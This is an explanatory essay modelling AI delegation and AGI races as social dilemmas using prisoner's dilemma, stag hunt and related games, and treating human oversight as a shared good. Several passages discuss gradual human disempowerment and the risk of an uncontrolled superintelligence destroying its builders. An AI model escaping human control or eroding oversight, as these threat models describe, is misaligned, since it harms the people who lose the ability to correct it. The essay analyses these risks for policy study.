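# Delegation to AI as a social dilemma among competing principals

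## Background: principals, AI agents and games with conflicting incentives

Firms, governments and individuals increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions that a person used to make or at least check. Whoever hands over a decision keeps the savings, and perhaps wins customers from slower rivals, while part of the harm from weaker human control falls on others. Each of them may therefore hand over more decisions than they would all choose together. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists call such a situation a social dilemma, in which players who each make the choice that is best for themselves all end up worse off than they could have been by acting together.

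### Two lenders

Two hypothetical lenders, Ash and Birch, compete to lend to small businesses in the same towns. Each must decide whether to let an AI system approve loans by itself or to require that a loan officer read the file first, with enough time to understand it and the authority to refuse the loan.

For most of the history of consumer credit, a person made the loan decision, but real banks now delegate some lending work to AI. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes the growing use of AI agents in mortgage lending. First Internet Bank of Indiana used AI agents to cut the compliance review for one type of government-backed small-business loan from eight to ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026)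 reports that TD, a Canadian-American bank, cut 15 hours from a mortgage decision with an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data. A bank can automate all of this and still have a person make the final loan decision, which is the step Ash and Birch are deciding whether to delegate.

The two lenders are *principals*. A principal is a firm, state or person for whom someone or something else decides. The AI system that decides or acts for a principal is its *agent*. A lender *delegates* when it lets its agent decide without effective human review, and shows *restraint* when it keeps effective review even though delegating would be cheaper or faster.

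The word "effective" matters because a lender can delegate without deciding to. If Ash's only credit officer signs four hundred approvals in an afternoon, Ash is delegating, even if its rulebook still requires the signature. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use "delegation" more broadly, for handing over a task together with authority and responsibility, under whatever monitoring the parties arrange. They borrow the term "span of control" from organisation theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage, and ask how many agents one expert can watch before getting tired and making mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask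 questions*, therefore advises banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

*Shared oversight* is the capacity of a market or society to notice, understand and correct what AI agents do. In the lenders' towns, it includes experienced credit officers who move between banks, examiners who have read enough files to recognise a bad one, and advisers who can explain a refusal to a borrower. Both lenders rely on this capacity but neither owns it, so if Ash stops training credit officers, Birch will find fewer to hire.

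Economists have long studied a different conflict, the principal-agent problem, in which the agent has its own aims and works against the principal it serves. Tomašev and colleagues extend this problem to AI. The conflict between Ash and Birch is instead between principals, and it can arise even if each agent does exactly what its lender wants.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose each lender chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is the value that a player puts on one of the four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels a player's payoff R (the "reward") if both cooperate, P (the "punishment") if both defect, T (the "temptation") if it defects alone and S (the "sucker" payoff) if it cooperates alone. Here restraint counts as cooperating and delegating as defecting. Ash's payoff comes first in each cell.

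| | Birch keeps review | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash keeps review** | R, R | S, T |
| **Ash delegates** | T, S | P, P |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players.

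Ash ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If Birch keeps review, Ash gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by delegating. If Birch delegates, Ash gets 1 by keeping review and 2 by delegating. Delegating is therefore dominant for Ash. Birch has the same ranking, so both delegate and get 2, when they would each have got 3 by keeping review. This game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first experiment on it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name.

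As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Ash does not have to predict what Birch will do or assume that Birch is rational. For the same reason, a promise from Birch is useless by itself. If Ash believes the promise, Ash expects 4 from delegating.

### Five games from four payoffs

Other rankings of the same four payoffs give other games. Three amounts determine which ranking holds: how much a lender saves by delegating, how much it takes from its rival, and how much of the damage it bears itself.

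| Game | Ordering | Best response to restraint | Best response to delegating | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Delegate | Delegate | Both delegate, though both prefer mutual restraint |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Keep review | Delegate | Two: both keep review, or both delegate |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Delegate | Keep review | Two: one delegates and the other keeps review |
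| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Delegate | Delegate | Both delegate, and both prefer that to mutual restraint |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Keep review | Keep review | Both keep review |

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives typical payoffs of 4 each for hunting the stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Lenders would face a similar game if investors paid well for loans from a market known for careful human review, but only when every lender in it was careful. If Ash thinks Birch will keep review with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to Ash on average and delegating is worth 3, so restraint is better only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds Ash should delegate, although both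 lenders do best under mutual restraint. Game theorists call delegating the *risk-dominant* equilibrium when it is the better choice at even odds, which in general requires T + P > R + S. The obstacle is mistrust, so a believable promise from Birch would remove it.

In *chicken*, the worst outcome is for both principals to delegate. Two lenders whose agents approve the same bad loans might together bring down the local credit market, although one alone would not. Each lender therefore wants the other to be careful instead.

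*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) maps how swapping two payoffs adjacent in rank turns one of these games into another. Swapping the top two payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, T and R, turns it into a stag hunt. A penalty for unreviewed approvals could make this change for Ash and Birch if it made delegating alone slightly worse than mutual restraint. Swapping the bottom two, P and S, turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, and swapping the middle two, R and P, turns it into a deadlock.

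That last exchange is easy to overlook because it changes nothing that an observer can see. Both lenders delegate in a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock. The games differ only in whether the lenders would prefer that neither delegated, and nobody observes that outcome. A count of banks that have automated their approvals therefore cannot show that the banks are in a dilemma. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats a warning about states from a fellow political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that anyone who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, because there may have been none.

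### Two ways of having no dilemma

Oye treats harmony and deadlock as cases in which problems of cooperation do not arise, because in harmony self-interest already leads to the mutual gain and in deadlock there is no mutual gain to reach. The lenders would be in harmony if unreviewed approvals cost Ash more in bad loans than they saved in salaries, whatever Birch did. They would be in deadlock if agents approved loans so cheaply and so well that both lenders were better off using them, even after counting any resulting damage to the lenders.

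From a distance deadlock looks like the gloomy case, the one where everybody defects. That impression comes from the decision to call restraint "cooperating". Exchanging the names of the two moves leaves the analysis of a game as it was, as *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, notes. So let delegating be the cooperative act. The old P is now the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, and the old R is now P. T and S change places too. The deadlock ordering T > P > R > S turns into

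S > R > P > T.

In this ordering, R is greater than T and S is greater than P, which are the only conditions *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) sets for a harmony game. Cooperating, which now means delegating, is therefore the dominant strategy, and both lenders are better off when both delegate than when neither does.

The relabelled deadlock is best described as only "harmony-like". *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) uses a narrower definition of harmony, in which mutual cooperation must be the best outcome for each player, whereas here each lender would most like to be the only one delegating. The ranking also doesn't determine which outcome has the highest combined value. If the two lenders' agents interfere with each other badly enough, one delegating lender and one careful lender could produce more value together than two delegating ones.

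"There is no dilemma" can therefore mean either that restraint is best for all the principals or that delegation is. A rule requiring human review is harmless and mostly redundant in harmony, where the lenders would keep review anyway, but it makes both lenders worse off in deadlock.

### Costs that fall on others

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. The classic example is a pasture open to every herdsman. Only the owner earns income from an extra cow, but all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each adds far more cows than is best for the group. Similarly, Ash alone keeps the money saved on loan officers, while the resulting loss of shared oversight affects the whole market.

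A *public good* is something people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air or national defence. Shared oversight is largely a public good. Birch benefits from a town full of competent credit officers even if Ash trained them all, so Birch has a reason to leave the training to Ash.

An externality does not by itself put the principals in a dilemma, because the people it harms may not be players. Suppose borrowers bear all the damage from unreviewed approvals. Ash and Birch could then be in a deadlock, with both preferring mutual delegation to mutual restraint. The harm to borrowers would still be a real problem, but an agreement between the lenders could not solve it, since neither would want one. A social dilemma *among principals* arises only if enough of the harm falls on the principals that they would prefer mutual restraint.

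### The claim that competition is enough

The pattern is old, but much of the current interest in its AI version goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse or with AI systems that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that incremental improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking", pose a substantial risk that people will eventually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently.

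Their mechanism starts from the reasons these systems serve people. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the second reason. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably fall behind firms that give AI substantial control, and may become unable to compete. States face the same pressure from rival states in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. Those that give in to the pressure eventually displace those that resist. As human participation shrinks, institutions have less need to serve human interests,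 and firms can spend their growing wealth on shaping the laws and opinions that might have stopped the process. All of this can happen simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives, even if no AI system seeks it.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect restraint to be hard to sustain. Limiting AI's influence usually means giving up something of value, and the more is given up, the stronger the temptation to get around the limits. If one country holds back alone, the strongest economies may develop in places where people have the least say. As their literature survey shows, parts of this argument are older. In 2023, Critch and Russell described a gradual handover of control to AI, driven by institutions competing to operate and trade faster.

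Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in prose, without specifying players and payoffs, deriving best responses or solving for an equilibrium. The one simple model they plot shows wages as AI takes over tasks. Their claim about competition can still be written in the notation above. If a firm does better by delegating when its rivals are careful, T is greater than R, and if careful firms lose ground to delegating ones, P is greater than S. Delegating is then dominant. But both inequalities hold in a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock, and competitive pressure alone does not determine how R compares with P. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe falls on humanity as a whole. Whether the competing firms and states would themselves be better off under mutual restraint is disputed and depends on how much each gains from delegating and how much of the damage it bears.

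## The basic delegation game and the payoffs that decide its type

A small numerical model can show which game competing principals are playing, given what each gains by delegating and what each loses. The model is an unpublished illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real market.

### A model of delegating in use

Each of *n* principals sets x to 1 if it delegates and to 0 if it shows restraint. The *private benefit* b is what a principal gains from delegating whatever its rivals do, such as the salaries it saves. The *relative gain* g is what it takes from rivals by delegating more than they do, and loses when they delegate more. For a lender, this could be the borrowers who go wherever the answer comes fastest. The *shared harm* H is the total damage that one act of delegating does to all n principals together. Each bears an equal share of it, H/n. Harm to borrowers and other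 outsiders is not part of H, because it does not affect the principals' payoffs. A principal's payoff is

b·x + g·(x − the others' average x) − (H/n)·(number delegating).

A principal that switches from restraint to delegating gains b + g and loses H/n, its own share of the damage. Delegating therefore pays privately if

b + g > H/n.

To see the effect on the group, add up all the payoffs. The relative gains cancel, because whatever one principal takes, its rivals lose. Each act of delegating adds b to the total and subtracts H, so it harms the group if

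b < H.

The principals face a social dilemma when both inequalities hold, which means that H lies between b and n(b + g).

For Ash and Birch, let b = 2 and g = 3. With n = 2, they are in a dilemma if H is between 2 and 10. Suppose H = 8, so each delegation does 4 in damage to each lender. If neither delegates, both get 0. If only Ash delegates, Ash gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. Birch loses 3 to Ash and bears half the damage, so it gets −3 − 4 = −7. If both delegate, the relative gains cancel and each gets 2 − 8 = −6. Whatever Birch does, Ash is better off by 1 if it delegates, and the same is true of Birch. Both therefore delegate and get −6 each, although each would get 0 if neither delegated.

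| Shared harm | Delegates alone (T) | Both keep review (R) | Both delegate (P) | Keeps review alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | −3.5 | Deadlock |
| H = 8 | 1 | 0 | −6 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| H = 12 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −9 | Harmony |

At H = 12, restraint is dominant and the dilemma disappears, because a lender's own half of the damage is 6, which is more than the 5 it would gain by delegating. With ten lenders sharing the damage, H would have to exceed 50 for restraint to be dominant. At H = 1, each act of delegating creates more value than it destroys, and both lenders are better off delegating.

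The principals in this model never delegate too little, as long as b, g and H are not negative. If delegating helps the group, b exceeds H, so b + g must also exceed H/n. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from evidence about the world. If Birch could learn from Ash's mistakes, for example, Birch would get some of the benefit of Ash's delegating, and Ash might wait too long to delegate.

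A deadlock can also become a dilemma when players take a delayed harm into account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game where each round gives a player 2.4 for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Each round is a deadlock on its own, but unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Unlike H, this risk falls on the player who takes it, but it changes the comparison between R and P in the same way.

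### How the shape of the harm changes the game

In the basic model, every act of delegating does the same damage, so Ash's gain from delegating does not depend on whether Birch delegates. The game therefore cannot be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, because in both, a player's best response depends on what the other player does.

Suppose instead that the first lender to delegate causes all the harm, lowering each lender's payoff by d, and that the second adds none. This could happen if one careless lender were enough to ruin the reputation of the whole local market. With d = 4, the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −7, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With d = 6, the game becomes a stag hunt. A lender that delegates alone now gets 5 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if neither delegates, but if Birch has already delegated, Ash still gains 5 by delegating too.

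The game becomes chicken if one delegating lender does no harm but each lender loses 6 when both delegate. Ash gets 5 by delegating alone. If Birch is already delegating, Ash gets −3 by keeping review and −4 by delegating too.

In the three cases below, mutual delegation causes each lender 6 in damage and leaves it with a payoff of −4. The cases differ only in how the harm arises.

| How the harm arises | T | R | P | S | Game |
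|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each delegator adds the same amount (H = 6) | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The first delegator causes all of it (d = 6) | −1 | 0 | −4 | −9 | Stag hunt |
| It comes only if both delegate (d = 6) | 5 | 0 | −4 | −3 | Chicken |

The type of game depends on how much damage one more delegating principal adds, and on whether that amount rises or falls with the number already delegating. An estimate of the total damage from delegation therefore does not identify the game. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,009 high-stakes scenarios from a repository of AI risks, and it includes prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken.

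### Two countries and one prize

Most published models of this kind are about developing AI, not using it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

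Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the value of adopting the technology afterwards. Countries that choose the same strategy have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country comes first with a fixed probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and Country 2's mirror them.

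| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

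For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so accelerating alone gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c = 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c = 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which makes it a stag hunt.

This is the delegation game in which the first mover causes all the harm, with b = 0, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) and d = c. Because b is zero, the countries gain nothing from getting AGI sooner, and mutual acceleration leaves both worse off by c, so the game cannot be a deadlock however small c is. Adding a benefit from earlier AGI that exceeded c would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version in which countries earn returns on their AI investments before AGI arrives.

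Two of the limitations they list would change the type of game. The country that comes second might do better than the one that comes first, because it benefits from the leader's work, a possibility they call plausible. If B exceeded A while the other assumptions stayed the same, staying at the baseline would be the dominant strategy. The danger might also be greater when both countries accelerate than when one does. If the second accelerator added enough danger, a country would do better to stay at the baseline even if its rival accelerated.

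### The risk at which the game changes

People who want their country to race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable in a close race because the temptation to break out would be too strong. An August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replies that this depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

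In the post's model, two sides can build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it keeps control with probability 1 − q, gaining W while the other side loses W. With probability q it loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are

T = (1 − q)W − qD, R = 0, P = −qD, S = −(1 − q)W − qD.

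Building is always better against a rival that builds, unless loss of control is certain, because P exceeds S by (1 − q)W. Against a rival that pauses, building is better only if T is above zero, which means that q is below

W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover risk and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With W = 1 and D = 9, building alone at a 5% risk is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so each side is tempted to build. At a 20% risk it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and neither side would build if it trusted the other to pause. The post calls a ratio of nine conservative, and notes that Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei have both put the risk at 10% or more.

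The ratio of D to W is a value judgement, and one reader of the post disputed it. Someone who cares most about what an aligned superintelligence could achieve in the very long run might value winning as highly as they fear doom. A leader who hopes that AI will prevent death from ageing has a personal reason to do the same. The reader also suggested that losing to a rival with similar values would not be so bad. The author replied that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes a deadlock at very low levels of risk.

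The post's model is again the game in which the first mover causes all the harm, with g = (1 − q)W and d = qD. A higher q makes the harm larger and the prize less likely, and both changes move the game towards a stag hunt. The author adds in a comment that this assumes only the winner's AI is dangerous. If a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause a catastrophe, a second builder would add to the danger, and pausing could become the dominant strategy when the risk is high.

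### How sure each side must be

How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the payoffs. Let *p* again be the probability that Ash assigns to Birch keeping review, now in the game where the first delegator causes all the harm. Ash gains b + g by delegating whatever Birch does. Its choice brings on the harm d only if Birch would have kept review, since otherwise the harm comes anyway. Ash should therefore keep review if

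*p* > (b + g)/d.

With d = 6, Ash must be more than five-sixths sure of Birch. In the RAND example with c = 3, a country must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival.

The same calculation shows that a risk above the crossover makes pausing worthwhile only if each side is confident enough that the other will pause. With D nine times W, each side would need to be certain of this at a 10% risk, about 81% sure at 12%, and about 44% sure at 20%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly concludes that dread of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from losing does not appear in the crossover formula. That payoff does affect how much trust each side needs. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, a side facing a 20% risk would have to be about 71% sure instead of 44%. The post itself identifies verification and assurance as the difficulty.

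Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already described the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. Under those assumptions, a rival might go to war to stop the project. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to.

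The payoffs in their table are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 0 and 2 if only one races. These fit their argument only if the state that races gets the 2. But if the table lists the row player's payoff first, as is usual, the state that holds back gets the 2, which makes restraint dominant. If the 2 instead goes to the state that races, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

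In a numerical example from the same paper, cooperation requires much more trust. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it expects a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. This threshold is higher than the table's because being left behind is as bad as losing control in the example, but only slightly worse than mutual racing in the table. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, which follows from the payoffs in their table but not from those in their example.

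Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar position by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because racing could bring catastrophe, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain lasting dominance, for example if rivals stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

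With these payoffs, racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the risk of catastrophe only when both states race. If a lone racer also risked catastrophe, as in the RAND model and the forum post, the payoff for racing alone would fall below 3 and the game would be a clear stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

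If the first player to delegate causes all the harm, increasing that harm does not deter a player that expects its rival to delegate anyway. The harm, d, is the same whether the player joins its rival or holds back alone, so it cancels out of the comparison. Similarly, in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a greater cost of shared ruin does not change the point at which players start racing to pre-empt each other. It only widens the range of conditions in which they race at an expected loss.

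Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, avoid this result by assuming instead that the chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing against a racing rival lowers that chance. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states, when the winner takes everything and capability largely determines who wins, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races to catch up, an outcome that symmetric models cannot produce.

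These papers disagree less about game theory than about three estimates: how dangerous it is to race alone, how much the winner gains, and how bad it is to be left behind. Root (2026) also moves from a prisoner's dilemma towards possible cooperation in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by adding cumulative existential risk to the payoffs. Watching what countries do cannot settle these estimates because, as Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the fact that people are racing does not show that it is in their interest. She compares them to cities that each hurry to pull in a wooden horse before their enemies do, without knowing what is inside.

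### What each parameter does

| Parameter | Effect on the type of game |
|---|---|
| Private benefit, b | Turns a dilemma into a deadlock once it exceeds the harm that mutual delegation does to each principal |
| Relative gain, g | Can turn harmony, a stag hunt or chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, but cannot create or remove a deadlock |
| Shared harm, H, equal for every act | Deadlock below b, prisoner's dilemma between b and n(b + g), harmony above that |
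| Number of principals, n, with H fixed | Can turn harmony into a prisoner's dilemma, because each principal bears a smaller share of the harm |
| Harm d to each of two principals, all caused by the first delegator | Deadlock below b, prisoner's dilemma between b and b + g, stag hunt above that |
| Harm d to each of two principals, only if both delegate | Deadlock below b, prisoner's dilemma between b and b + g, chicken above that |
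| RAND's gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Prisoner's dilemma above c, stag hunt below it |
| Risk of losing control, q, in the forum post | Prisoner's dilemma below W/(W + D), stag hunt above it |

### Assumptions that belong to development races

The comparisons of T with R and of P with S apply to any two principals, and any two principals in a stag hunt need to trust each other. But several assumptions behind the stag-hunt results are harder to apply to firms that merely use AI.

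A development race has one prize and an end. In the RAND model, exactly one country develops AGI first, and in the forum post, the first superintelligence prevents or defeats all later ones. Ash and Birch, by contrast, compete for borrowers every month with no set end, and a lender that falls behind this year may recover the next.

The harm also differs, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy both countries, so it makes sense to assign all the damage to the first builder. Shared oversight is more likely to weaken gradually as more principals delegate, so the second and the hundredth delegator may each add to the damage. When the damage is spread evenly across delegators, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or harmony, and more trust between principals does not change what they do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) studies people using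 AI rather than states building it, and arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. Individuals benefit from relying on AI, but without communication or institutional rules, their combined choices lower the standards by which everyone judges what is true.

Extinction would also harm the racing countries themselves, whereas lenders can leave borrowers with much of the damage from bad approvals. Ordinary delegation brings savings even when it wins no customers, so b is positive, unlike in the RAND model and the forum post, where it is zero. Both differences make deadlock more realistic for lenders than for the countries in those models.

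Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model by pointing out that very few states have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. Some development models include more players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models many firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A lender that buys an AI system decides how much of a loan officer's time to keep paying for, rather than how to divide research spending between speed and safety.

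## Human oversight as a shared good

When Ash cuts the time its loan officers spend on each file, it makes more bad loans and weakens the oversight that both lenders rely on. In the illustrative model, Ash's extra bad loans reduce its private benefit b, and only the damage to the shared oversight counts toward the shared harm H. Ash has good reason to pay for review that prevents its own losses, so any shortfall is likely to be in review that supports the shared oversight.

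### What the principals have in common

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is *excludable* if its provider can keep others from using it, and *rival* if one user's benefit leaves less for others. A pure public good is neither. Shared oversight has several parts, which differ in whether they are excludable or rival.

| Part of shared oversight | Can a provider exclude others? | Does one user's benefit reduce another's? |
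|---|---|---|
| Pool of trained reviewers | Hardly, since any lender can hire officers whom another trained | Yes, an officer working for Birch cannot review for Ash |
| Regulators' ability to read what firms do | No | Examiners' knowledge: no. Their hours: yes |
| Professional standards of verification | Hardly, unless a professional body reserves them for members | No |
| Chance that someone notices a common fault | Yes, if the finder keeps quiet | No |
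| Ability to return to human operation | Yes for a firm's own staff, no for people it might hire in an emergency | Yes, when many firms need the same people at once |

The pool of reviewers is what economists call a common-pool resource. Like a fishing ground, it is open to outsiders, and each use leaves less for others. The pool can also shrink while every reviewer keeps their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues from research on automation that heavy use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it.

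Standards are different. If "reviewed by a loan officer" reliably means that someone read the file, Birch can rely on the phrase without using it up. A lender that puts the phrase on files nobody read makes it less useful to both.

Firms that depend on the same technology can be exposed to the same faults. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) notes the concern that agents built partly on the same components could share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. If Ash and Birch buy their agents from the same vendor, one alert officer can protect both firms, as long as the officer's employer shares the warning.

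A firm's ability to return to human operation mostly benefits that firm alone, until a failure hits many firms together. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a result by Singh and colleagues that people keep this ability only if they work on at least a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, an AI that fails half the time requires people to work on two thirds of cases, and one that fails 10% of the time requires 91%. A firm must therefore pay more to keep people who could replace the AI as the AI improves, and a firm that expects to borrow its neighbours' staff in an emergency will not pay to keep its own.

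*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds the same imbalance among AI developers. Many parties benefit from robustness, but the costs fall on whoever slows down, narrows the use of a system or keeps standby capacity.

### How separate efforts add up

In the usual theory of public goods, the amount available to everyone is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules often fit better. Under a *weakest-link* rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, and under a *best-shot* rule it is the largest. Economists also study goods with a *threshold*, where contributions achieve nothing until there are enough of them.

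| Form | Oversight available to all | Example among lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All contributions together | The number of experienced credit officers in the area |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Public trust that a scandal at one lender would destroy |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Finding and publishing a fault in software that all of them use |
| Threshold | Nothing until enough contribute | An examiner's comparison of error rates, which needs data from most lenders |

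AI development offers possible examples of the two extreme forms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns of an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, that could make the public lose trust in the whole industry, which would be a weakest link. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small open models, so that independent researchers can build safety tools that also work on the large ones. One good tool could serve every company, as in a best shot.

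Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows how the form changes what self-interested players supply. A player's payoff is vP(X) − cx, where X is the oversight available, P(X) is the chance that it works, v is what working oversight is worth to the player, x is the player's effort and c is the cost per unit of effort. Suppose that P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), v = 10 and c = 1 for both lenders.

In the sum case, Ash gains from adding effort as long as 10e^(−X) is above 1, so it stops at X = 2.3, where oversight works 90% of the time. The two lenders together gain 20e^(−X) from each extra unit, so the best level for the pair is X = 3.0, where oversight works 95% of the time. In the weakest-link case, the joint gain is the same, but raising X by one unit takes a unit of effort from each lender. The best level for the pair is therefore 2.3, which is also what each lender would choose if it trusted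 the other to match it, so there is no shortfall. But any lower level at which the two match, including zero, is also an equilibrium, because neither lender gains by doing more than the other.

In the best-shot case only one lender should make the effort, and it stops at an effort of 2.3, although 3.0 would be best for the pair. Hirshleifer concludes that underprovision is worse under best shot than under the sum, but in Varian's model it is equally bad in both cases. Varian assumes that an extra unit of effort costs a player the same however much effort the player is already making, so splitting the work between two players does not lower the total cost.

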